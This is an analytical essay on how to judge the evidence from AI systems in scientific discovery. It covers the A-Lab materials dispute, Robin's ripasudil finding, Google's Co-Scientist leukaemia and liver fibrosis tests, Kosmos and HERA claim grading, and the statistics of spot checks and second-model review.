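Laboratory experiments seldom give an answer as quickly or clearly as a demonstration of a software flaw, which takes minutes to run and either gives the user an administrator's rights or does not. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Repeating an experiment, unlike repeating a correct calculation, can also give a different result. Two dishes of cells from one batch can respond differently to the same drug, so researchers have to judge whether a difference is larger than chance would produce.

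### What an experiment tests

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described another difference in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). A scientist who deduces a prediction from a hypothesis also relies on assumptions about the instruments, the materials and the rest of the theory. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the experiment does not show which. One of Duhem's examples was Léon Foucault's demonstration in 1850 that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's followers, who held that light consists of particles, had deduced that it should travel faster in water, so many physicists thought Foucault's result disproved the particle view. Duhem replied that it disproved only the combination of that view with everything else Newton's followers had assumed, so someone could have kept the particle view and changed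 another assumption.

Successful predictions have the same weakness, because a mistaken assumption can produce the expected result even if the hypothesis is false. Proof checkers also rely on assumptions, such as those about the kernel and the processor. But these are the same for every theorem, so people can test them thoroughly once, whereas almost every experiment depends on new ones.

In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), the American philosopher Deborah Mayo argued that a correct prediction supports a hypothesis only if it comes from a *severe test*, one that the hypothesis would very probably have failed if it were false. The false-accept rate has to be low for the particular ways this hypothesis could be wrong, not just on average. Researchers mostly achieve this with controls. For example, they usually dissolve a drug in a liquid before adding it to cells, so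 they treat other cells with the liquid alone. If only the cells given the drug respond, the liquid wasn't the cause. Each control rules out one of Duhem's alternative explanations, but researchers can't rule out all of them.

How severe a test is depends on the claim as well as the experiment. An experiment in a dish may severely test the claim that a drug kills certain cells, but it hardly tests whether the drug will help patients.

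### The A-Lab's new materials

In November 2023 a team led by Gerbrand Ceder at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had attempted 58 new inorganic compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them. Calculations had predicted the compounds would be stable. Models trained on published papers generated recipes, and robots mixed and heated the powders. Software then decided from X-ray data whether each product contained the intended compound. A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so each compound produces a characteristic pattern of peaks.

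Leslie Schoop of Princeton, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues examined the products and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), they criticise the automated fitting of the X-ray patterns as unreliable and describe a problem with the predictions, which gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, and the disordered version is frequently a compound that chemists already know. The team judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds of this kind.

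The ordered and disordered versions of a compound can have very similar X-ray patterns, so software that looks for the ordered version is likely to report a success even when the product is the disordered one. The products had therefore not passed a severe test of being new, and running more syntheses through the same software would only have added false discoveries.

Ceder replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. He conceded that a person could fit the X-ray data better, and his team offered further analysis to support its results. This reply defends the laboratory better than it defends the claim that the compounds were new. The robots ran for 17 days and made many of the intended mixtures of elements, but showing that a compound is new requires a check that can distinguish it from known ones.

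### Robin and a drug for the ageing eye

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, announced a system named Robin in May 2025. It combines language-model agents that search the scientific literature with one that analyses data, while people carry out the experiments. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes using the system to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A layer of cells behind the retina normally engulfs and digests debris from the light-sensitive cells, but does this less well in people with the disease.

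After reviewing 151 papers, Robin proposed ten mechanisms to investigate, and its top-ranked proposal was to make these cells engulf more. It then reviewed about 400 papers and suggested 30 existing drugs, which a language model ranked by comparing them in pairs. According to the preprint, the researchers tested the top five, one of which was a combination of two substances. However, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) gives the number tested as ten.

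The researchers treated cells with a drug for an hour, added beads that glow in acid, and waited three hours. A cell that engulfs a bead moves it to an acidic compartment for digestion, so brighter cells should have engulfed more beads. Control cells received only the solvent. One of the five candidates, Y-27632, made cells engulf more beads. Robin used the results to propose more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. Ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma, had the largest effect.

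Duhem's problem arises at several points here. Robin had suggested giving the cells fragments of real light-sensitive cells, but the researchers used beads because those were available. The result is relevant to the disease only if cells treat beads much as they treat debris. A drug might also brighten the cells by making the digesting compartment more acidic, without making them engulf more, and the solvent control would not detect this.

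The size of the effect depended heavily on who analysed the data. Robin's agent found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. The instrument records every particle, so an analyst has to decide which signals come from single living cells, and these decisions change the result. A later account gives a 1.89-fold increase for the automated analysis, close to the human figure. Robin can run ten analyses and look for a consensus, but all ten come from the same model and may share a mistake. All three figures show an increase, but ripasudil was the best of ten drugs in a noisy test, so luck may have inflated even the lower figures.

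The idea was not entirely new. A paper that Robin found had already shown that Y-27632, a ROCK inhibitor like ripasudil, improves uptake in cells from human donors. Ghareeb and colleagues maintain that nobody had proposed ROCK inhibitors for the dry form of the disease on these grounds. Tran, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, quotes the reply that people can debate how obvious the idea was but that it will help patients. That prediction goes well beyond the evidence from an experiment with cells. An obvious hypothesis does give readers more reason to believe the result than a surprising one would, because the earlier paper is independent evidence that this class of drugs works on these cells.

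Building on early results also has a risk. Avestimehr and colleagues model a generator that retrains on whatever passes, and show that early acceptances can crowd out right candidates that the generator could once have reached. In their model, pulling each new version back towards a fixed starting point prevents this. Robin did not retrain, but its first success shaped its next proposals, and a false success could have done the same.

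The work appeared in *Nature* in May 2026 with further evidence. Rodriques and colleagues report a test in human retinal stem cells taken directly from tissue, and say that Robin found another candidate, KL001, which affects the cells' daily rhythm and which nobody has given to people. The claim has also become more modest, from "a novel treatment" in the preprint to "promising therapeutic candidates" in the *Nature* abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026). Nature Asia (2026) notes that these candidates still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

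### Google's Co-Scientist

Google's AI co-scientist, presented in 2025, uses several agents built on Gemini models. The agents propose and criticise hypotheses, compare them in a tournament and revise the best. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, report laboratory tests on leukaemia and liver disease.

| Question | Who chose what to test | Tested | Worked |
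|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia | Oncologists, from the system's top 30 | 5 drugs | 3 |
| The same, but only drugs with no earlier evidence | Experts, from the system's ranked list | 3 drugs | 1 |
| Targets for drugs against liver fibrosis | Experts, from the system's top-ranked ideas | 3 targets | 2 |

Four of the eight single leukaemia drugs failed, and most of the candidates were never tested in a laboratory. Yet according to a caption in the paper, experiments verified all of the system's hypotheses. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues more cautiously that such results justify only the claim that the system produced candidates that experts helped select and that experiments in laboratory dishes then supported.

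The leukaemia experiments measured the drug concentration that halves cell survival, so a lower figure means a more potent drug. The researchers used four lines of leukaemia cells and, as a control, one line of blood cells without leukaemia. Binimetinib, an existing drug for skin cancer, halved survival at about 2 nanomolar in three of the leukaemia lines and at a far higher concentration in the control. In an earlier clinical trial, binimetinib alone had limited success in patients who had already received many treatments, so the system suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients. In a later analysis, however, the system recommended it for frail patients who had already received many treatments, a group close to the one in that trial. No experiment in the paper tests either recommendation.

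KIRA6 was the one success among the drugs without earlier evidence. These are its results.

| Cells | Concentration that halves survival (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a, leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1, leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6, control | 180 |
| HL-60, leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13, leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the healthy control cells, which is the most favourable of four comparisons. HL-60 and MOLM-13 cells tolerated more of the drug than the control cells did, so doses that harmed these leukaemias would also have harmed the healthy cells. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 may work best on leukaemia cells that resemble stem cells, as KG-1a cells do. This may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so the same results can't be a severe test of it. They ran each experiment three times, which reduces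 the effect of chance but doesn't show whether other stem-like leukaemias would respond.

The experiment also does not show why the drug worked. The system proposed KIRA6 because it blocks a protein called IRE1α. But other researchers had reported in 2019 that KIRA6 strongly inhibits KIT, a different protein that drives some leukaemias. To test the proposed mechanism, researchers could remove IRE1α from the cells and see whether the drug still kills them.

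The two other drugs in this group show that an experiment can also reject a correct candidate. The paper reports that they had little effect on MOLM-13 cells, but KIRA6 also had its weakest effect on that cell line. If the researchers had tested KIRA6 only on MOLM-13 cells, they might have dropped it.

The leukaemia tests did not include drugs picked at random or by oncologists working without the system, so it is unclear how much better than usual three successes in five are. The system chose from about 2,300 approved drugs in the initial search, and many cancer drugs kill leukaemia cells in a dish.

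### Liver fibrosis and a question with a known answer

The liver study did compare the system's suggestions with a human's. In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) grew organoids, small clumps of human liver cells, from stem cells and added a protein called TGFβ to make them produce scar tissue. Each organoid contained a fluorescent label that showed how much collagen it was making. The system had suggested three targets, all of which affect how cells switch genes on and off. Gary Peltz of Stanford, one of the paper's senior scientists, chose two others from the literature.

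Drugs against two of the system's targets prevented scarring without poisoning the cells, while a drug against the third did not work and was toxic. Neither of Peltz's choices worked. The controls were good and included untreated organoids, organoids that received only TGFβ, and drugs known to prevent scarring. The team repeated the main measurements in at least three batches, with more than 30 organoids per treatment, and each run took at least 25 days. But the team added the drugs at the same time as TGFβ, so the experiment tested whether they prevent new scarring, whereas most patients need treatment for scars they already have.

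Two of the system's three targets succeeded and neither of Peltz's two did, which is weak evidence that the system chooses better than Peltz. If the two successful targets had been distributed by chance among the five, both would have been among the system's three 30% of the time.

The drugs were less new than the announcement suggested. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics, quoted in Kowatek's *Can Google’s new research assistant AI give scientists ‘superpowers’?*, said that there was "nothing new here" and that scientists already knew all of the drugs reduce fibrosis. Peltz answered that the drugs he chose himself had more published evidence behind them and still failed. Google DeepMind (2026) adds that only a handful of papers had linked one of the drugs to liver fibrosis. These positions are compatible, because the system may have been useful for picking out neglected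 evidence even though the idea was already in print. Google gave a small amount of money for the tests and employs several of the study's authors, so a replication by an unconnected laboratory would be valuable.

The cancer drug vorinostat prevented 91% of the changes in DNA packaging that TGFβ caused. This figure doesn't measure the reduction in scarring or predict how much a patient would benefit.

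José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London, who study pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria and can carry genes for antibiotic resistance, tested the system in a different way. Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* explains that they asked it how one such element could appear in so many species, a question they had considered for more than ten years and had recently investigated in unpublished experiments. Within two days, the system produced a top-ranked hypothesis that matched their own finding, that the elements attach themselves to tails from different viruses that infect bacteria.

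The system could not influence this check, because the experiments were already finished. However, it had access to a 2023 paper by the same team that described these elements taking viral tails, so it had less left to work out than it first appeared. The match adds little support for the biological finding, which rests on the team's experiments. It is evidence about how good the system's hypotheses are, but from only one question.

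### Anthropic's enzyme finding

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes. A search like this can show that genes exist and look like known ones, and other biologists can confirm that from the same databases. Biologists need experiments to find out what the enzymes do, which was still unknown in early October.

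That month, CNN reported that the discovery might not have been Claude's alone. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team had no access to them.

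None of this makes the enzyme system less real. If the two groups worked independently, their agreement supports the finding. The dispute does affect who deserves credit and how to judge the generator. If people told Claude where to look, the result is weaker evidence of what 950 agents would find on their own next time.

### Whether the origin of a hypothesis matters

Eamon Duede, who with Davey defended knowledge from transparent proof checkers, has argued that people who worry about the reliability of AI often misunderstand what scientists use it for. As Rathkopf (2026) summarises Duede's view in *From Hallucination to Reliability*, AI is a tool for discovery that narrows down the hypotheses worth considering, and these become candidates for belief only when someone tests them. If so, the AI doesn't have to be reliable, because the test alone justifies the belief.

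Rathkopf replies that discovery and justification are often intertwined. Scientists decide which suggestions to pursue partly based on how reliable they think the source is. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, received funding because its developers had good theoretical reasons to expect accurate predictions, not just interesting ones. This shows that a source's reliability affects what scientists test, but Duede could accept that and still deny that it affects what they should believe after the test.

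Rathkopf's stronger argument concerns the workflow, meaning the model together with the procedures that remove or flag its errors. Rathkopf shares Goldman's reliabilist view, on which anything that makes the workflow more reliable bears directly on justification. But Rathkopf does not think a good track record is enough, because judging whether it carries over to new conditions requires knowledge of the subject.

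The formula for belief after a pass settles part of this disagreement. Suppose a laboratory test passes 80% of the drugs that work and 5% of those that don't. The table compares a drug picked from a list where 1% work with a drug from a generator whose proposals work 20% of the time. It assumes that further tests have the same error rates and that their errors are independent.

| Chance that the drug works before testing | After one pass | After two | After three |
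|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% | 99.9% |

After one test, one drug is probably useless and the other is probably effective, even though both had the same result. Rathkopf is therefore right that the origin matters when the check can err, as most laboratory checks can. If the check never passed a wrong candidate, both rows would be 100% throughout, and Duede would be right. Duede is also nearly right after several independent tests. But repeats of the bead experiment would not be independent, so a second test would have to use different cells or real debris from the retina.

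Mayo would object to this use of the table. She denies that a hypothesis gains support from being drawn from a pool in which many hypotheses are true, because the makeup of the pool doesn't affect how well this one has been tested. She is right about testing, since the experiment is equally severe in both rows. But someone deciding whether to start a clinical trial needs to know how likely the drug is to work, which depends on both the test and the pool.

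In practice, nobody knows the right starting chance for Robin or Co-Scientist. Three successes in five tests are compatible with a long-run pass rate between about 15% and 95%, and that rate would describe the system and the oncologists together.

People also sometimes have to rely on an answer before they can test it. Rathkopf discusses SEEDS, a system that typically produces 512 possible weather maps from a few conventional forecasts. Waiting two weeks would show whether the forecast was right, but people have to decide today whether to prepare for a storm. Some of the maps may be physically impossible, and nobody can screen for every such fault. The forecast can still be reliable, because each map contributes little to it and the developers compared the resulting probabilities with past weather they kept out of training.

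AlphaFold 3 sometimes predicts a neat fold in a part of a protein that has no fixed shape. To counter this, it generates many structures and ranks them. The ranking penalises structures in which atoms overlap and favours those that leave more of the protein exposed, because shapeless regions are usually exposed. A separately trained part of the network also estimates how accurate the result is around each atom. The developers tested these estimates on proteins outside the training data, and low scores did identify the shapeless regions. A biologist can therefore start from a success rate for the region of interest instead of an average for the whole system.

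The designers could build such safeguards only because biologists already knew a lot about proteins, and Rathkopf doubts that anyone can do the same where comparable knowledge is missing. Hypotheses about new treatments are closer to that situation. Across 203 research goals, the ratings Co-Scientist uses to rank its proposals rose as it spent more time computing, but they come from a tournament that it judges itself. To find out whether highly rated drugs are more likely to work, researchers would have to test drugs from the top and bottom of the ranking without knowing which were which. Google's experts instead chose their five drugs from the top 30, and FutureHouse began with the top five.

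## Research reports of which only part can be checked

A laboratory can test a single hypothesis, for example that a drug makes retinal cells engulf more debris. But many AI systems now write reports that combine calculations, citations and explanations. A reader can rerun the calculations and look up the citations, but usually has no comparable way to check whether the explanations are right or the findings matter.

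### How scientists graded Kosmos

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind, also called Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific. Several of its developers had also built Robin. A scientist gives Kosmos a data set and a broad question, and it works alone for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it starts up to ten tasks for agents that write code to analyse the data or search the literature. Summaries of their results go into a shared record, the "world model", which Kosmos uses to choose the next cycle's tasks. An average run involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Every statement in the final reports cites either a paper or the code that produced it.

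Kosmos's developers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists, who did not see its code or citations, to mark each as supported or refuted. The published percentages fit only these counts.

| Kind of statement | Graded | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

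With only 19 interpretations graded, the true rate for that row could be anywhere between about a third and four-fifths. The three rows also measure different things. To grade a data statement, the scientists did their own analysis and compared the results. To grade an interpretation, they were told to assume that the results behind it were correct and to judge only whether it was a reasonable inference from them. If an interpretation rests on one data result, and errors in the two are independent, the chance that the result is correct and the interpretation is reasonable is 0.855 × 0.579, or about 50%.

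A run typically yields 75 to 100 claims, so at the overall error rate 15 to 20 of them would be wrong. The grades describe the 2025 version of Kosmos. Edison has since rebuilt it as an agent that writes code and talks with the researcher as it works (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026, *How We Built Kosmos*).

### A right answer on wrong evidence

In *HERA*, Gomez, Bittner and colleagues (2026) graded each claim made by a different kind of research agent. HERA runs experiments on very thin electronic devices at low temperatures. Its main task was to work out the stacking order of the carbon sheets in a device, which affects how the device conducts. An expert had already measured each device and sealed the conclusion. Two Claude models then measured the same four-layer device, with and without the laboratory's library of written methods. The expert graded the agents' claims in shuffled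 order, without knowing which session each came from. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Session | Right stacking order? | Choices of what to measure | Readings of the data | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, with library | Yes | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Fable 5, with library, repeated | Yes | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Opus 5, with library | Yes | 0.85 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Fable 5, without library | Yes | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
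| Opus 5, without library | No | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.40 |

In every session, the agent was better at deciding what to measure than at reading the results. In the session in the fourth row, the agent named the right stacking order as confidently as the expert, but two of its four lines of evidence were wrong. Someone who checked only the answer would have trusted the evidence too. In the repeated session, the verdict included the right stacking order but lost marks for a false claim about the device.

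Grading interpretations is an unreliable check. A second expert regraded 56 of the claims and gave the same mark on only 65% of the items in them, though most of the other marks differed by a single step.

### Splitting a report into claims

Celik and Al-Hashimi advise researchers to isolate each claim and then choose a check that suits it. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a factual statement in a machine-written paper should trace back to a publication, a data set, a recorded experiment, a runnable analysis or a formally verified deduction.

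One Kosmos report compared the brains of cooled mice with those of mice kept warm. In one class of membrane fats, the polyunsaturated share was 31.0% in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. The report described this as a "modest yet coherent shift" and a sign that the membrane adapts to cold in a way that could help preserve its function. The passage contains or implies at least six claims.

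| Claim | Check |
|---|---|
| The shares were 31.0% and 30.0% | Rerun the code |
| The difference is larger than chance would produce | Redo the statistical test, and ask whether it suits the data |
| Polyunsaturated fats keep membranes fluid in the cold | Open the source and read the passage |
| The shift is an adaptation that helps preserve the membrane | None in the report |
| No other change in the membrane cancels it out | None in the report |
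| The finding is new and important | None in the report |

The last three claims are the ones left unchecked. The scientist who graded this passage was told to take the numbers as correct but still rejected the fourth claim. The untreated mice fell between the two groups and did not differ clearly from either. The change might also be too small to matter, and other changes in the membrane might offset it.

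A reader can check a mathematical step by redoing the derivation. In a study of diabetes, Kosmos invented a score for ranking genetic variants, which multiplies the probability that a variant is causal by one plus points for other evidence. Anyone can recompute the scores, but that doesn't show whether they identify the variants that matter. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos tends to invent measures that are statistically sound but hard to interpret.

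Each of these checks can fail if done superficially. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an audit of numbers in papers written by AI agents. Of 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A checker who only searched the files for each number would have passed all 47, so the checker also has to confirm what the number measures.

Citations need similar care, because a claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it, and false even if the source does. In one example from *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), an AI report stated that Britain's competition authority had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the authority's own page. That page exists and covers the investigation, but gives the closing date as 3 November. In another example, the claim was true but the cited page had never existed.

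Rerunning an analysis also requires its materials. Of 24 AI research systems in *Autonomous Research Agents*, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run. According to Mo, who cites a study of two such systems, logs also matter because some serious faults, such as testing on data used in training or reporting only the best of many results, are easy to miss in the finished paper. These faults can leave a conclusion unfounded even when every number in the paper is reproducible.

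### Naming the unchecked remainder

Omissions are the hardest part of the remainder to notice, because there is no sentence to check. *DealsFlow* (2026) covers 20 AI-written reports on start-up companies. Reviewers found 84% of the 240 cited claims fully supported and 93% at least partly supported. They also found nine material issues that the reports had not mentioned and that checking all 240 claims would not have revealed.

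An omission can also reverse a conclusion. HERA once searched a device for superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance, and concluded that there was none. It had measured resistance everywhere it looked, but had stopped just short of the region where the resistance vanishes. After the operator pointed out that it had not used the full range, it found the superconductor. To check a claim that something is absent, a reader therefore has to check how much of the range was searched as well as the measurements.

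A claim can also be too new to check against published work. *CONFIRM* (2026), a study of AI claims about brain scans, used published evidence to label 96 claims as supported or unsupported. Another 221 had no direct evidence in the literature and did not count towards the system's score. Leaving them out was reasonable, but the score therefore covers only claims that other scientists had already examined, and a researcher looking for discoveries would care most about the rest.

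A summary should therefore include the part that was not verified. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) gives results for 77,272 claims by four AI agents. Of these, 1.4% were refuted, 44% were fully verified, and 35% were partly verified. The rest were unverified or outside the categories that the check could handle. A summary that said only that almost nothing was refuted would be accurate, but it would leave a very different impression from one that said less than half was fully verified.

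Scores that count only successes can mislead too. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, put agents in simulated worlds with invented laws and counted how many laws each agent found. They point out that an agent that finds three laws and makes up two more scores the same as one that finds three and stops there. A reader who believed the first agent's report would be wrong about two of its five laws.

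Writers can show readers where the checked part of a report ends by labelling their interpretations, though this doesn't make the interpretations any better. One rule in *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) confines interpretation to labelled blocks and requires everything outside them to be descriptive and tied to a figure, table or data set.

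### Turning interpretation into something testable

Some of the remainder can be made checkable. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, did this for three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation by testing whether the genes Kosmos had singled out did better than genes picked at random.

The first hypothesis was that cells with more active DNA-repair genes respond more strongly to radiation. Across the four cell types in the data, the relationship was weak and in the opposite direction, and 76% of random sets of five genes showed a relationship at least as strong. The second was that two genes predict how breast cancer cells respond. One did no better than chance, but only 0.4% of random genes did as well as the other, CDO1. The third was that a set of 12 genes predicts the return of prostate cancer. The set ranked patients better than 98% of random sets did, but its effect size was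 ordinary. Nusrat and Nusrat count one hypothesis as supported, one as uncertain and one as false.

Their comparison with random genes is a good way to check whether a pattern deserves an explanation, but it is weaker for CDO1 than it looks because they used the same data as Kosmos. If Kosmos chose CDO1 by scanning thousands of genes for a strong correlation, CDO1 would stand out from random genes even if the correlation were luck. New data would show whether it was, and a laboratory experiment could then test whether the gene causes the response.

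### What the checked part says about the rest

Readers who find that a report's numbers and citations are correct tend to trust the rest of it more. This is sensible only if errors in the checked and unchecked parts have a common cause, such as a careless author.

Suppose half of all reports come from careful runs, in which 2% of claims are wrong, and half from careless ones, in which 20% are wrong. Suppose also that these rates apply to every kind of claim. If we check ten random calculations in a report and all are right, the report is 88% likely to be careful, because 82% of careful reports would pass this check but only 11% of careless ones would. The expected error rate among the unchecked claims falls from 11% to about 4%.

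Now suppose that careful and careless runs differ only in their calculations, and that 40% of interpretations are wrong in both. The same ten clean checks then leave the error rate for interpretations at 40%. Interpretations might be wrong for reasons unrelated to the calculations, for example because a model has learned to write confident conclusions. Mitchener and colleagues suspect something like this, since Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

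A reader who extrapolated from Kosmos's statements about data and literature would have overestimated how many of its interpretations were reasonable. Of the 83 such statements that were graded, 84% were right. At that rate, 16 of the 19 interpretations should have been reasonable, but only 11 were.

The inference from the checked part of a report to the rest is weakest when the checkable part is also the easy part, as it often is. An agent can rerun its own code and fix whatever crashes before anyone sees the report, but it has no such test for its explanations. Developers also train and compare models on tasks whose answers they can score. Effort goes where errors are easy to detect, so error-free calculations may show only that someone had a way to check them.

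In one Kosmos study, the measured changes in the main chemicals agreed almost perfectly with those in the scientists' own analysis. Kosmos then concluded that the cooled brain had been recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA instead of making new ones. But the data gave the amount of each chemical only at a single moment, which can't show how fast the brain was making it, so the agreement between the two analyses was no evidence for this conclusion.

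### How much a spot check shows

Nobody has time to check every claim in a long report, so readers check a few. Suppose that five claims in 100 are false and a reader picks ten at random. She misses all five only if they are all among the 90 she skipped, and the probability of that is

90/100 × 89/99 × 88/98 × 87/97 × 86/96 = 0.58.

So she finds no false claims 58% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the five false claims, she would have to check 45 claims. If only one claim were false, she would have to check 95.

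Ten clean checks set an upper limit on the error rate. If a share *e* of the claims in a long report is false, ten random checks all come out clean with probability (1 − *e*)¹⁰. This drops to 5% when *e* is about 26%. At 95% confidence, the reader can therefore rule out error rates above 26%, but not a rate of 20%. She needs about 30 clean checks to lower the limit to 10%, 59 to lower it to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%. These limits hold only if she recognises every false claim she checks.

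The sample also has to be random. A reader who picks the ten claims with the clearest citations learns only about claims of that kind. Even a random sample may include too few of the claims that matter most to show how reliable they are. Ten statements drawn from the 102 in the Kosmos evaluation would include about two interpretations, and both would pass a third of the time even if only 58% of interpretations were reasonable. Sampling each kind of claim and reporting its results separately is better. Mo suggests automatic checks for everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and full review when the stakes are high. The random sample is worth keeping even with a good flagging system, because it can reveal errors that nobody thought to flag.

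### Chains of steps

These figures apply to a report whose claims are separate, so that a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. But many reports are chains, in which a measurement supports a pattern, the pattern supports a mechanism, and the mechanism supports a recommendation. If ten steps each have an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole chain has only about a 60% chance of being right.

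Checking nine of the ten steps removes nearly all of that risk if the last step is as sound as the others. But if the unchecked step is an interpretation with a 58% chance of being right, the chain has at most a 58% chance of being sound, however many times someone reruns the other nine. The argument therefore supports the recommendation no more strongly than its weakest unchecked step allows. The recommendation may still be true for some other reason, as HERA's answer was when half of its evidence was wrong.

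Researchers should therefore focus on the doubtful step that the most other claims depend on, even if it takes the most work to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi call checks that researchers have put off "verification debt", and suggest keeping a map of which later claims depend on each unchecked one.

### Proofs that expose their own errors

Spot checks do poorly on ordinary reports because a mistake can be confined to a single sentence. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem shows that formal proofs can avoid this problem. Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Shmuel Safra, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved it in the early 1990s.

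By the PCP theorem, anyone with a fully formal proof can rewrite it in a longer form that a checker can test by reading a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the proof is valid, the checker always accepts it. If the statement has no valid proof of the permitted length, the checker rejects any purported proof at least half the time. Such a statement has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 independent rounds.

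The rewriting spreads every piece of the proof over the whole text. For example, the numbers 2, 5 and 10 are the values of *x*² + 1 at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, and they can be rewritten as the list of its values at every *x* from 1 to 1,000. If somebody changes the 5 to a 6, the simplest curve through the three numbers becomes the line 4*x* − 2, which agrees with *x*² + 1 only at *x* = 1 and *x* = 3. Changing one of the three numbers therefore changes 998 of the 1,000 values, and checking one random place would almost certainly reveal it.

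A real checker has no correct copy to compare with, so the encoding turns the rules of the proof into equations among the entries. The checker reads a few entries and tests whether they satisfy those equations and fit the kind of curve a proper encoding would produce. Someone who tries to hide a false step has to break the equations in many places.

Ordinary prose has no such redundancy. In a medical answer, writing 175 beats per minute instead of 170 changes only one digit. Nobody could just encode the report either, because the theorem needs exact rules for what counts as a valid step, and no such rules exist for a claim like "this shift is an adaptation". Cryptographic proofs like those from OpenVM use related methods and would spare a reader from rerunning the code for the parts of a report that are pure computation. The reader would still have to decide whether it was the right analysis.

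### A second model as the checker

Asking another model to review the rest is quick and much less expensive than asking an expert, so it is attractive under the rule for when a check is worth doing. How much it helps depends heavily on the information available to the second model.

Models judge reports well when they can compare them with a known answer, which readers of real reports don't have. In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), AI agents investigated simulated laboratories, and a model compared 126 of their reports with the hidden truth. People reviewed 29 borderline labels and changed only one. The model classed 69 of the reports as plausible but wrong. The sample contained extra failed runs, so this is not a typical error rate, but it shows that many reports can look reasonable and still have a false main conclusion.

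The next best case is when claims can be compared with a trusted document. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system in which a model checks each claim against official guidelines. Experts reviewed 100 claims that the model had accepted and found five errors, all small distortions, such as a recommendation moved up a grade. A second model had refuted three of the five and marked another as unverifiable. Of the accepted claims that the second model disputed, 27% were wrong, compared with 2% of a random selection, so disagreement between models is a good guide to which claims an expert should check.

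Agreement was less conclusive. The sample contained more disputed claims than a random sample would have, so four out of five probably overstates the share of errors that a second model would flag. After correcting for this, the researchers estimate that about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims are wrong, with a range of about 95 to 960.

When a claim requires judgement, experts' verdicts are a weak standard for a model to match, because the experts disagree with each other. In *NewsBench* (2026), experts judged whether claims in AI-written news were supported. Their agreement was 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One claim was that "most states" openly criticise the legitimacy of the UN Security Council, and people can reasonably disagree about how much evidence "most" requires. An AI judge agreed moderately well with the experts' final labels, but it tended to reject claims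 that they had accepted.

Models can still be useful for broader comparisons. In *Mechanist* (2026), three experts and two models scored 48 attempts by three AI systems to reproduce published research, and all five ranked the same system first. Averaging over many attempts cancels some of a judge's mistakes, but it can't help a reader who wants to know whether one particular interpretation is right.

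The main danger is that the second model makes the same mistakes as the first, and a reader takes their agreement as confirmation. All five HERA sessions on the four-layer device at first took a pair of peaks in the data as a sign that the device had two different regions, when the peaks are a normal feature of that stacking order. Both models came from Anthropic, and the laboratory's library didn't mention the feature.

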